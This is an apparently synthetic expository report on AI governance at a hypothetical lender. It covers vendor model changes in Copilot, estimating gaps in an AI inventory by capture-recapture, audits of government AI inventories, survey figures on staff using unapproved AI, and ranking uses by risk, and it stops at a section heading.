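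The companies behind an AI product can change quickly. On 7 January 2026, Microsoft began switching on models from the AI company Anthropic in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, for most commercial customers, a month after giving administrators a setting to refuse them. The models were off by default in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. Microsoft then introduced a separate setting for Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint in those regions, due to take effect on 4 May. That setting would be on unless an administrator changed it, according to the copy of Microsoft's notice in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*.

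Microsoft announced a further change on 9 July in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), telling administrators that Copilot could now use models that OpenAI runs on its own systems. The setting was initially off and was due to turn on automatically on 24 July unless an administrator opted out. It did not affect the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs itself, so Copilot could now use OpenAI models run by either company.

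If a US firm listed Copilot in its AI inventory in December 2025 and did nothing afterwards, its entry would have the right product name but an incomplete list of vendors by August 2026. Purchasing records and traffic logs would probably look much the same as before. The change in vendors would appear in the software settings and in Microsoft's notices, which an administrator may read without thinking of the inventory. Some employees would also have seen it, since Copilot displays an indicator when it uses Anthropic's models.

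Microsoft gave notice and an off switch, but banks told AFME that vendors were adding AI features without consulting them, and that notice often came too late or was unclear. AFME asks vendors to release AI features separately from other updates, so that a bank can delay the AI without delaying unrelated improvements. It also asks vendors to let banks switch the features on or off for individual users or groups. A firm can write these terms into new contracts, but for existing software it mainly needs a named person who reads each vendor's notices and updates the inventory.

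### Estimating how many uses are missing

Suppose the lender finds 30 uses of AI through purchasing records and 32 through a separate search that combines network logs with interviews. Sixteen appear in both results, so the combined list has 30 + 32 − 16 = 46 uses. The lender can also use the overlap to roughly estimate how many uses neither search found.

The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists devised it to count animals. They catch 30 fish in a lake, mark them and release them. Later they catch 32 fish and find marks on 16. Since half of the second catch is marked, the 30 marked fish are probably about half of all the fish in the lake, which makes 60. In general:

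estimated total = (found by search A × found by search B) / found by both

For the lender this gives 30 × 32 / 16 = 60, so about 14 uses are missing from its list of 46.

The calculation assumes that finding a use in one search makes it neither more nor less likely to turn up in the other. If both searches miss the same uses, that assumption fails, and the formula estimates only the uses that the searches can find. Suppose neither search can find the 10 uses on staff's own accounts. The lender's two searches still find 30 and 32 uses, but all of them come from the other 50. By chance, about 30 × 32 / 50 = 19 uses would appear in both results. The list would hold 43, and the estimate would be 30 × 32 / 19, or about 51. The lender would conclude that it was missing 8 uses when it was missing 17.

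A milder version of the problem is almost unavoidable. Both searches find a busy, expensive tool because it has a contract, generates plenty of traffic, and is remembered in interviews. They can both easily miss a small tool that one person uses once a quarter. This increases the overlap between the searches and lowers the estimate of what they missed.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. A purchasing record might list "document software" while an interview lists "reading incomes". If the lender mistakes four such pairs for separate uses, the overlap falls from 16 to 12 and the estimate rises to 80. Searching in different places has the same effect. If purchasing records mostly reveal vendors' products and interviews mostly reveal uses of the office assistant, the two will overlap little, however complete the list is.

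Even when the assumptions hold, chance can shift the estimate a lot with numbers this small. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 7, so a rough 95% range for the total is 46 to 74. The lender might therefore be missing anywhere from 0 to 28 uses. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer such ranges to single figures because ranges carry more information.

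Software inspection is the closest tested parallel to an AI inventory. Several people read the same document separately and list the faults they find, and the overlap between their lists indicates how many faults remain. Researchers introduced this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004).

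Tests of capture-recapture in software inspections give reason for caution. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested several versions of the method on data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software work does not fully meet its assumptions. They got better estimates by adding a correction based on past experience.

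The lender has only two "inspectors" in this example, so it should treat 60 as a reason to keep looking, not as a count. It would do better to run four separate searches, using purchasing records, logs, code search and interviews, and to save each result before merging them. Whenever an AI tool fails or a vendor announces a change, the lender can also test the inventory by checking whether it already included the affected use.

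### How complete real inventories have been

The best public evidence comes from governments, because outside auditors check their inventories. A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) examined the inventories of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

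The inventories have grown quickly since then. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Brookings puts the rise at 69% because it starts from a different total for 2024. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* reports 2,133 uses for that year. The trade publication FedScoop reports that the 2025 total includes pilots, planned uses and uses that agencies had already retired (about 9%), and that it leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, so the total doesn't measure how much AI is in operation.

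The GAO's March 2026 audit of the IRS gives the most detailed picture of one organization. The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in its first public list in August 2022. The GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, about half. More than a quarter omitted the expected benefit, and nearly a tenth omitted basic information such as whether the tool was already in operation.

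The IRS also recorded many uses late. It started 43 of them before August 2022 but did not add them to the internal inventory until 2023 or later. One tool, which looks for employees who might misuse IRS systems, began in November 2022 but wasn't added until June 2025. Other uses were missing, including ID.me's use of AI and several tools that help criminal investigators gather information online. Officials responsible for missing entries knew about the agency's AI rules but didn't realize that the rules applied to AI from contractors. The GAO found some omissions, but nobody knows how many others there were.

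The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found in September that the inventory omitted a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the pilot met the federal definition of a high-impact use, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

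An AI inventory can contain all the required information and still reveal little. The GAO found the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory. But when asked about monitoring for harm from a face-recognition app that immigration officers use, the department answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" and gave no results or error rates. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) adds that an earlier audit found 66 uses that the department had left out of its public inventory without formal justification. At the IRS, auditors found no testing documents for four of the five high-impact uses they examined, although staff said they had checked the data, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

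Dutch auditors found a similar gap between use and disclosure. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 government bodies reported 433 AI systems, only 5% of which appeared in the public Algorithm Register. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that not every system has to be registered. The auditors also warned that organizations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The lender's managers would have the same incentive if a higher rating meant more work.

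Evidence from banks is thinner. In *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, Moody's reports an early-2026 survey of 79 model-risk professionals. All the banks surveyed had more models than two years earlier, and about a fifth of commercial banks had over 1,000. More than half of the respondents described their governance as mature. But the survey counts only the models that banks list, so it doesn't show how many they miss. Moody's also sells inventory software.

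A better indication comes from an EU trial of the registers in which financial firms must list their technology suppliers. The EBA (2024), the EU's banking authority, and its sister agencies ran 116 data checks on each register. Only 6.5% of registers passed them all, and half of the rest failed fewer than five checks. PostTrade 360's *ESAs quality in registers of information under DORA not out of reach* adds that missing mandatory information caused 86% of the errors. Firms took part on a "best efforts" basis and could submit partial registers, so the later official registers may well be better. The checks could detect an empty field, but not necessarily a supplier that a firm had forgotten.

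### Can an inventory stay current?

Critics object that an inventory is paperwork and is out of date by the time anyone finishes it. They are right that it goes out of date quickly. If the lender compiled a perfect list of 60 uses each January and started two new uses a month, the list would be missing 24 by the end of the year. Changes to existing uses, such as a new model inside Copilot, would add to the errors.

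Maintaining the list also takes a lot of staff time. The IRS began reviewing the quality of each entry in 2024, which meant meeting the people responsible for each use. It suspended the reviews in early 2025 after losing staff, and officials told the GAO that they would accept entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit, since they preferred a partial entry to none. The GAO wanted the agency to require key fields from the start.

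The IRS officials were partly right, because a long form discourages people from reporting. But a name and a contact don't identify the upstream model or where the output goes. The lender could start by asking for five things: the owner, the task, the product, the upstream model if known, and what the output feeds into. It could require the full entry only for uses that could do serious harm.

The usual reply to the critics is to automate the inventory. Moody's reports that many banks are moving from periodic inventories to continuous discovery, with central platforms that track changes in use, ownership and risk almost as they happen. One way to do this is to send every call to an upstream model through a gateway, a piece of software between the firm's tools and the provider. The gateway records which tool made the call, when, and to which version of the model. The firm can also withhold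 the digital key an agent needs to enter its systems until someone registers the agent's owner and permissions. An unregistered agent then can't do much, so the firm no longer has to rely on people remembering to register agents.

Automation works well for recording facts that computers already hold. A gateway can record that the lender's complaint sorter switched to a new model version at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, but not that the compliance team has begun using the sorter's output in reports to regulators, because people decided that among themselves. Owners still have to confirm the purpose, where the output goes and the fallback. They can do this when the gateway detects a change, such as a new version or a tenfold rise in calls, as well as once a year.

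The larger limit is that a gateway covers only some uses of AI. At the lender, it would cover the 12 in-house tools but record none of the 10 uses on staff's own accounts. For the 20 uses of the office assistant and the 18 vendor features, the lender would still depend mostly on interviews, notices and contracts.

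## Finding and handling AI that staff use without approval

To find the 10 uses on staff's own accounts, the lender has to ask employees about something they may have reason to hide. If it punishes the first people who answer honestly, employees will probably tell it less the next time it asks.

### Three kinds of shadow AI

Most discussion of shadow AI concerns unapproved tools. An underwriter might paste an applicant's bank statements into a personal chatbot account to get a summary. Nobody at the lender has reviewed that provider, agreed how long it may keep the data, or added the use to the inventory, so the use is ungoverned from the start.

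Staff can also use an approved tool for an unapproved task, like the underwriter who asks the office assistant to judge an applicant's income. The tool is in the lender's records, but the lender hasn't approved or validated it for that task. Staff may also use the free version of an approved tool, which the company's contract may not cover. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) describes a survey by the security company BlackFog, in which 34% of employees used free versions of tools their company had approved.

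The newest kind of unapproved AI is an agent or automation that an employee builds. Suppose a loan officer asks a coding agent for a script that reads a shared inbox every night and updates the loan files. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains that such software runs with the user's privileges, and that a script of a few dozen lines has no installer for a software inventory to detect. The script therefore bypasses the lender's controls on permissions and system changes. The lender's records would list the script's 2 a.m. edits under the loan officer's name, and if the officer left and the updates stopped, nobody might know why. In BlackFog's survey, 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval.

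Canale and Soulis also argue that these automations can multiply, because some are agents that can build more. For example, if every ten automations at a firm lead to two new ones each month, and the firm finds and retires one of the ten, the total grows 10% a month and more than triples in a year. They use their growth model to argue which rates matter, but have not measured those rates in real firms.

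### Why survey figures range from a quarter to three quarters

Near the low end of survey estimates, 27% of government professionals told Thomson Reuters that they use AI tools their organization has not approved (Butler, 2026, *Shadow AI in government*). At the high end, a survey by the career site Resume Now found 76% (HRD, *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*).

Several other surveys fall between them. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers one by the computer maker Lenovo, and Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* covers one by the news site Cybernews. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, presents the results for PagerDuty, a software company. WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff use other software, published *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026).

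| Sponsor | Sample | What the survey counted | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Professionals across industries, with government staff shown separately | Tools the organization has not sanctioned | 34% overall, 27% in government | AI tools for professionals |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organizations with at least 1,000 workers | AI use outside the governance of the IT department | One-fifth to one-third | Computers and workplace IT services |
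| WalkMe | 3,750 executives and workers in 14 countries | Unsanctioned tools in the past 30 days | At least 45% of workers | Software for technology adoption |
| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US employees at companies with over 500 staff | Tools the employer has not approved | 49% | Software that stops data leaks |
| Cybernews | 1,003 employed US adults | Tools the employer has not approved | 59% | Security news and reviews |
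| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff in four countries, at companies with at least $500 million in revenue | Use despite believing that policy forbade it | 66% | Software for running IT operations |
| Resume Now | 1,020 employees | "Personally sourced" tools | 76% | Help with résumés |

Differences in question wording explain part of the range. A tool that workers find for themselves isn't necessarily forbidden. In the Resume Now survey, 52% of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, and someone at such a firm may break no rule by using a chatbot. The period covered also matters, because more people will have used an unapproved tool at some point than in the past 30 days.

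A survey with more senior respondents would also produce a higher overall rate of unapproved AI use. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* reports that 93% of executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used unapproved tools, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals.

PagerDuty's result is harder to explain, because its figure is the second highest even though its wording was the strictest. Respondents had to believe they were breaking policy. One likely reason for the high figure is that large companies have more rules to break. In PagerDuty's sample, 86% believed their company had a formal AI policy. Only 10% of the Cybernews respondents said their employer strictly prohibited shadow AI, and 23% said it had no policy on the subject. Janke also describes the 66% once as a share of all office professionals and once as a share of those who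 have used AI. If the second description is correct, the overall rate is lower.

Some figures on unapproved AI use change as people repeat them. APMdigest reports that 60% of employees in a survey by the software company ManageEngine were using unapproved tools more than they had a year earlier. ITOps Times gives the same figure as the share who admitted using such tools at all. Another popular statistic, from a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is that employees at over 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) correctly repeats it as a share of companies. A company with one such employee counts as much as a company with a thousand, so the figure does not show how many workers do this.

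Most of the sponsors sell products that a worried manager might buy. BlackFog's product blocks leaks, and PagerDuty recommends moving staff to platforms with built-in governance. The Cybernews release quotes an executive at nexos.ai, which sells AI tools to businesses, calling for secure approved tools. These interests give sponsors a reason to choose broad questions and alarming headlines, though they don't make the numbers false. For a large firm, the most useful figures cover a set period, such as WalkMe's 45% and the finding in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. Given Lenovo's lower estimate, the lender might start by assuming that between a quarter and a half of its staff use shadow AI in a typical month.

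### Academic studies and records from computers

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest academic study. The consultancy KPMG helped fund it, but University of Melbourne researchers ran it independently. The sample included more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School. Of these, 44% had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The study's overall measure of inappropriate or complacent use includes people who answered "rarely", so the rates for any one month are probably lower.

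At least 17% of those employees, the difference between the two figures, had hidden their use of AI without admitting to any breach of policy. Some people may hide permitted use because they want credit for the work. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) found similar secrecy both in and outside the workplace. Of the 180 language model users surveyed, 62% had kept some use secret.

These studies still depend on what people are willing to report. Computer records avoid that problem but have other gaps. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's examination of nearly 10,000 software developers' work environments. About half contained at least one connector that lets an agent reach other tools or data, and 43% had two or more AI coding programs. Some of the connectors were missing from the central inventory, but the figures don't show how many broke a rule. Developers also use such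 software far more than underwriters do.

### Using a coin to ask about hidden use

The lender can get more honest answers from its staff with a method called randomized response, which *Hidden Topics* (2026) traces to a 1965 paper by Warner. In one simple version, each employee flips a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads says "yes", and anyone who gets tails truthfully answers the question, "Have you used an AI tool for work in the past month that the firm has not approved?"

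Suppose 400 employees take part and 260 of them, or 65%, say yes. About 200 will have got heads and said yes regardless of the truth. The other 60 must come from the 200 or so who got tails, so the true rate is about 60 / 200 = 30%. In general:

share saying yes = ½ + ½ × true rate

true rate = 2 × share saying yes − 1 = 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30

A manager who sees a "yes" can't tell whether it came from the coin or from the employee's behaviour, but the answer still makes it more likely that the employee uses unapproved tools. If 30% of the 400 employees use them, all 120 will say yes and will make up about 46% of the 260 people who do. The lender should therefore still keep names off the answers.

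The coin also makes the estimate less precise. With 400 answers, the 95% range is roughly 21% to 39%. The lender would need over four times as many people to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answered truthfully. Some people also break the rules. If one in ten of those who got heads refused to say yes because it felt like a confession, the share of yeses would fall to 60% and the estimate to 20%.

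A list experiment avoids the false "yes". Half the staff see four harmless statements, such as "I cycled to work this month", and the other half see the same four plus one about using unapproved AI. Everyone reports only how many are true. If the averages are 1.6 and 1.9, the difference of 0.3 again suggests that 30% of staff use unapproved AI. However, *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) warns that list experiments are highly likely to fail and provide only a total for the group.

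The lender can also ask a random group of employees directly. If 12% of them admit to using unapproved tools and the coin method gives 30%, roughly three in five users are hiding their use. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes how to combine direct and indirect answers. These methods don't identify the tools or the tasks, but the lender would learn how much its inventory is likely to miss, and perhaps which departments to approach first.

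### Why staff use it and managers allow it

Many employees turn to outside tools because the official ones are missing or worse. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of respondents had approved tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Employers may not notice the problem. Lichtenberg reports that 88% of executives in WalkMe's survey thought their staff had adequate tools, compared with 21% of workers. Slow approval can also lead staff to use outside tools. Butler blames slow purchasing in government, since an employee can open a free chatbot immediately.

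In BlackFog's survey, 60% of respondents agreed that using unsanctioned AI was worth the security risk if it helped them work faster or meet a deadline. Habit probably also contributes to unapproved use, because 89% of the people in PagerDuty's survey who used AI for their jobs had first used it outside work.

Often, though, staff don't know the rules. WalkMe found that 34% of workers did not know which AI tools their employer had approved, and only 21% had ever been warned about AI policy. Yet 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for using shadow AI, and 62% of the same executives thought its risks were overstated compared with the risk of using AI too little. A worker could therefore be punished for breaking a rule nobody had explained, by an executive who didn't consider the breach very dangerous.

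Some employees hide their use of AI because they fear how it will look. In PagerDuty's survey, 33% of those who used AI for a work task would conceal it to avoid scrutiny from managers. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. An analyst who finishes a day's work in an hour may worry that the firm will need fewer analysts. Lichtenberg argues that this kind of fear leads some workers to avoid AI altogether. The figures don't show how much fear of replacement, embarrassment and fear of punishment each contribute to concealment.

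Managers often know that their staff use unapproved AI. Among Cybernews respondents who used unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager was aware of it and supported it. In BlackFog's survey, 21% of employees expected their employer to "turn a blind eye" as long as the work was done on time. Tacit consent leaves the employee in a weak position, because the manager benefits from the faster work but can deny having approved the tool if customer data leaks. It also makes a policy hard to enforce from above. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders, and they may be right, given the Cybernews figure for executives.

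### What IBM's breach figures can show

According to the best-known estimate, shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a data breach. The figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), a study of 600 organizations that had suffered breaches. The average breach cost $4.74 million at organizations with high levels of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with low levels or none.

The $670,000 is therefore a difference between two groups of organizations, regardless of what caused their breaches. The Journal of Accountancy instead presents it as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI over one caused by sanctioned AI. For a similar comparison, IBM reports $4.63 million for breaches involving shadow AI and $4.46 million for those involving an attack on the organization's AI models or applications, a difference of only $170,000.

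The 2026 study covers breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), shadow AI was involved in 43% of incidents, up from 20%, and those breaches cost an average of $5.39 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. IBM's own summary, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), does not update the $670,000 figure for high versus low levels of shadow AI.

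The 2025 and 2026 figures can still be roughly compared. If the 43% of 2026 breaches that involved shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, and all breaches averaged $4.99 million, the rest averaged about $4.69 million. Breaches involving shadow AI would then have cost about $700,000 more than the others in 2026, compared with about $240,000 more in 2025 by the same calculation. The 2026 gap happens to be close to $670,000, but it compares breaches rather than organizations.

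Neither gap shows that shadow AI caused the extra cost. An organization with a lot of it may also be larger, or careless about security in general. IBM warns that its sample was not scientific and that its analysis left out variables that might explain the results. In its 2025 list of factors associated with higher costs, shadow AI added $200,321 and the adoption of AI tools in general added $193,511, so much of the extra cost may come with any use of AI, approved or not. IBM also recruits a different set of organizations each year, and better detection could account for some of the jump from 20% to 43%.

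Because every organization in the study had suffered a breach, the lender can't use the figures to estimate how likely a breach is or how much it would save by eliminating shadow AI. The figures also leave out harm that involves no leak, such as a bad loan that an underwriter approved after a chatbot misread the applicant's income.

### Bans, licences, amnesty and monitoring

No controlled trial appears to have compared the main responses to shadow AI, so the evidence for each is indirect.

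A firm can announce a ban quickly and block public chatbots on its network at little cost. Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves risk almost unchanged, but that result depends on the model's assumptions. The claim that bans lead staff to hide their AI use more comes largely from companies that sell alternatives, including the identity-software firm Okta and Thomson Reuters. It is still plausible, because an employee who can't open a chatbot on a work computer can photograph the screen with a phone, which leaves nothing in the lender's logs. Punishment has not stopped people either. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of employees who used AI outside company policy had faced formal consequences, such as a warning.

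Blocking still makes sense for a narrow purpose. The lender could block staff from uploading customer data files to unknown services while leaving other sites open. This would prevent fewer legitimate uses, and staff could more easily understand the reason for it.

Licensed alternatives address the most common complaint, which is that the company offers no approved option. In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight in that case. At an assumed $25 per person per month, licences for 400 employees would cost the lender $120,000 a year. But employees may not switch. Of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' study, 70% used free public tools, while 42% used tools their employer provided.

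People who do switch to the approved tool may use it for the same unapproved tasks. The lender would then have a contract and perhaps a log, but no test of whether the tool suits those tasks. It is not clear that training prevents this. Gillespie and colleagues found that 63% of employees with AI training reported inappropriate or complacent use, compared with 46% of those without it, and a difference remained after adjusting for how often people used AI. Trained staff were also more likely to check AI output critically. They may recognize more of their own mistakes, or feel confident enough to ignore the rules.

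An amnesty with registration is the only one of these responses that asks employees to describe what they do. For example, the lender could promise not to punish employees for any past use they report within 60 days, and ask them for the five facts on its short inventory form. It would then let each use continue, move it to an approved tool, or stop it. The closest evidence is a study of 27 unofficial IT systems, which Canale and Soulis summarize. Once organizations found those systems, they phased them out, replaced them, or kept them, with either IT or the business managing them. The study shows what a firm can do after a disclosure, but not how many employees would report their use because of an amnesty.

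The main drawback is the staff time needed to review reports, and slow reviews would discourage people from submitting them. If an employee reports having pasted customers' account numbers into a public chatbot, the lender can forgive the employee but may still be legally required to tell customers or regulators. It should explain this before anyone registers. Senior managers could register first, since so many employees believe the rules don't apply to them.

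Monitoring can find AI that staff don't report, but it can easily mistake ordinary programs for agents. Canale and Soulis tested their detector on 12 artificial agents and on ordinary programs that behaved like agents but connected to services without AI. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged all the ordinary programs. The detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs. About one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently. If the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would miss such an agent about 4% of the time. The detector missed agents that ran only briefly, and the test took place on a single workstation.

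When the detector finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge, but it does not block anything or read the user's work. This should damage trust less than secret surveillance would, but the test did not measure whether people changed their behaviour. More intrusive monitoring, such as recording everything staff type into a chatbot, would create a new store of sensitive data and give people another reason to use AI on their own phones instead.

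For the lender, the order of these measures probably matters more than which ones it chooses. It could first provide a tool that staff want to use and publish a one-page list of what is allowed, then run the amnesty, and only afterwards start monitoring and discipline. It could also repeat the coin survey to see whether hidden use had fallen. With 400 answers each time, a drop from 30% to 18% could still be due to chance, so the lender would need to survey more people or wait for a larger drop before concluding that its approach had worked.

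## Ranking, approving and validating each use

The lender's reasonably full list contains 60 uses of AI, and the lender has only a few validators. It can't test every use as thoroughly as its credit score, so it ranks them and spends most of its effort on those that could do the most harm. A rank that is too low is hard to discover, because the use then gets little of the testing that would reveal the mistake.

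### Two ways to rank a use

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies rank models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is what the model is for. Assessing it takes judgement, and the agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. Either exposure or purpose can make a model material. For an immaterial model, it may be enough for a bank to identify the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material.

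That guidance excludes generative AI, but the lender can still use its method. The OCC suggests a different method in its framework for examiners. A bank may rank a use by its potential consequences, how much agency people have given the system, and how closely they oversee it. Morrison Foerster's list of relevant factors includes whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, and what the system has permission to do.

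Here is how four of the lender's uses might rank under each method.

| Use | Exposure and purpose | Rank by materiality | Consequence, reversibility and autonomy | Rank by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading applicants' incomes | Feeds the credit score for every applicant | High | Can cause a bad loan, which is hard to undo. Nobody checks each figure | High |
| Drafting credit memos | Influences every loan an underwriter reviews | High | Can also cause a bad loan, but an underwriter edits the draft and decides | Medium |
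| Agent for missed payments | Small refunds and transfers on a few accounts | Low | Moves customers' money before anyone looks | High |
| Tidying meeting notes | Internal records only | Low | Staff read the notes and can correct them | Low |

The methods disagree about the memo and the agent. If the agent makes 2,000 refunds a month of up to $40 each, it can give away at most $80,000, which is little compared with a loan book. But it can also move money between a customer's accounts, and a wrong transfer could leave someone unable to pay the rent. The lender could give each use the higher of its two ranks. This is cautious, but three of the four uses would then rank high, so the ranking wouldn't save validators much work.

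The draft guidelines from Singapore's monetary authority included complexity among the factors for assessing risk. ASIFMA (2026), a trade body for financial firms in Asia, objected that complexity is not a reliable guide to risk, which comes from how a firm uses AI and how much the firm relies on it. The authority issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). Expectations about oversight and risk-management systems take effect in October 2027. Those about controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

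ASIFMA's objection is especially strong for embedded AI. The lender's 45 uses all run on the same complex model, so the lender can't use the model's complexity to rank tidying notes against reading incomes. Complexity still affects how hard a use is to test, and a lender should plan for that after it has decided which uses matter.

According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the draft guidelines also separate inherent materiality, the risk before a firm applies any controls, from residual materiality, the risk that remains with controls in place. This distinction helps with a weakness in the OCC's method. If the memo tool ranks medium because an underwriter checks every draft, a manager might use that rank to justify checking only one draft in ten. The rank would then depend on a check that most drafts no longer receive. To avoid this, the lender could use the inherent rank to decide how much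 testing and oversight a use needs, and the residual rank to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The total that individual ranks hide

Suppose the lender ranks ten of its 60 uses high and the other 50 low. Each low-ranked use handles 2,000 items a month and makes a harmful error in 0.5% of them. Each high-ranked use makes 5,000 decisions a month, with a harmful error in 0.2% of them.

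low-ranked uses: 50 × 2,000 × 0.005 = 500 harmful errors a month

high-ranked uses: 10 × 5,000 × 0.002 = 100 harmful errors a month

Each use in either group produces ten harmful errors a month. The low-ranked group produces five times as many errors in total because it contains five times as many uses, but a reviewer who checks one use at a time would not see that problem.

However, errors in high-ranked uses usually cost more. *AI Governance and Risk Management*, a March 2026 guide from IBM's regulatory consultancy, IBM Promontory, suggests estimating the loss by multiplying the error rate by the number of users and the average cost of correcting an error, then varying each figure to see how the loss changes. The lender can make a similar calculation with its own totals.

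| Average cost of a low-ranked error | Average cost of a high-ranked error | Monthly cost, low-ranked uses | Monthly cost, high-ranked uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| $200 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $320 | $1,000 | $160,000 | $100,000 |

The low-ranked uses cost more in total whenever a high-ranked error costs less than five times as much as a low-ranked one. In the table's top row, a high-ranked error costs fifty times as much, so the lender is right to concentrate on the ten high-ranked uses. But a few expensive errors in the low-ranked uses can make their total cost higher. If 490 of the 500 low-ranked errors cost $20 each and the other ten cost $15,000 each, perhaps because a misfiled complaint turned into a legal claim, the average cost of a low-ranked error rises to about $320.

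The lender therefore needs a rough error rate for the low-ranked group, which it can estimate by pooling the uses. Reviewers could check 12 items from each of the 50 uses, or 600 in all. If they found no harmful errors, the lender could be about 95% confident that the group's average rate was below 0.5%. Reaching the same confidence about each use separately would take 600 items per use, or 30,000 in all. However, a pooled sample can miss one bad use, because a use with errors in 10% of its items would add only about one error to the sample.

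A shared label can also hide differences in risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, markets and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low-risk, whether it came from a sound company or from complex bundles of mortgage securities (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). The lender's "low" label could likewise cover both a tool that tidies notes and one that sorts complaints.

### How a use outgrows its rank

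The memo tool began as a drafting aid. Suppose that in January, underwriters change its recommendation in 20% of memos and spend 15 minutes on each memo. By September they change 2% and spend three minutes. The tool, its instructions and the official process have not changed. The inventory still records that an underwriter decides, but in practice the tool's draft has become the decision, or nearly so.

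Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may reassess a use after a material change. This kind of drift is easy to miss because nobody makes a change that would prompt a reassessment. The lender therefore has to choose, in advance, measurements that would reveal the drift, such as how often underwriters alter the recommendation, how long they spend on a memo, and how many loans the tool affects. A sharp change in any of them would trigger a new ranking.

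A fall from 20% to 2% could also mean that the drafts have improved. To find out, the lender could have a few underwriters decide some applications without seeing the draft. If they disagree with the tool on 15% of those cases, while underwriters who see the draft change only 2%, the second group is probably deferring to the tool.

Staff can also use a tool for a different job, like the underwriter who asks the office assistant to judge an applicant's income. *Prioritize these 4 processes to balance innovation and responsibility*, from the bankers' association ProSight, gives the example of a bank that uses a fraud-detection model to judge loan applications, where the patterns in the data are different. When staff need only send a new request to an upstream model to do this, the lender would need usage records or interviews to find out.

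### Conceptual soundness when the provider keeps its data

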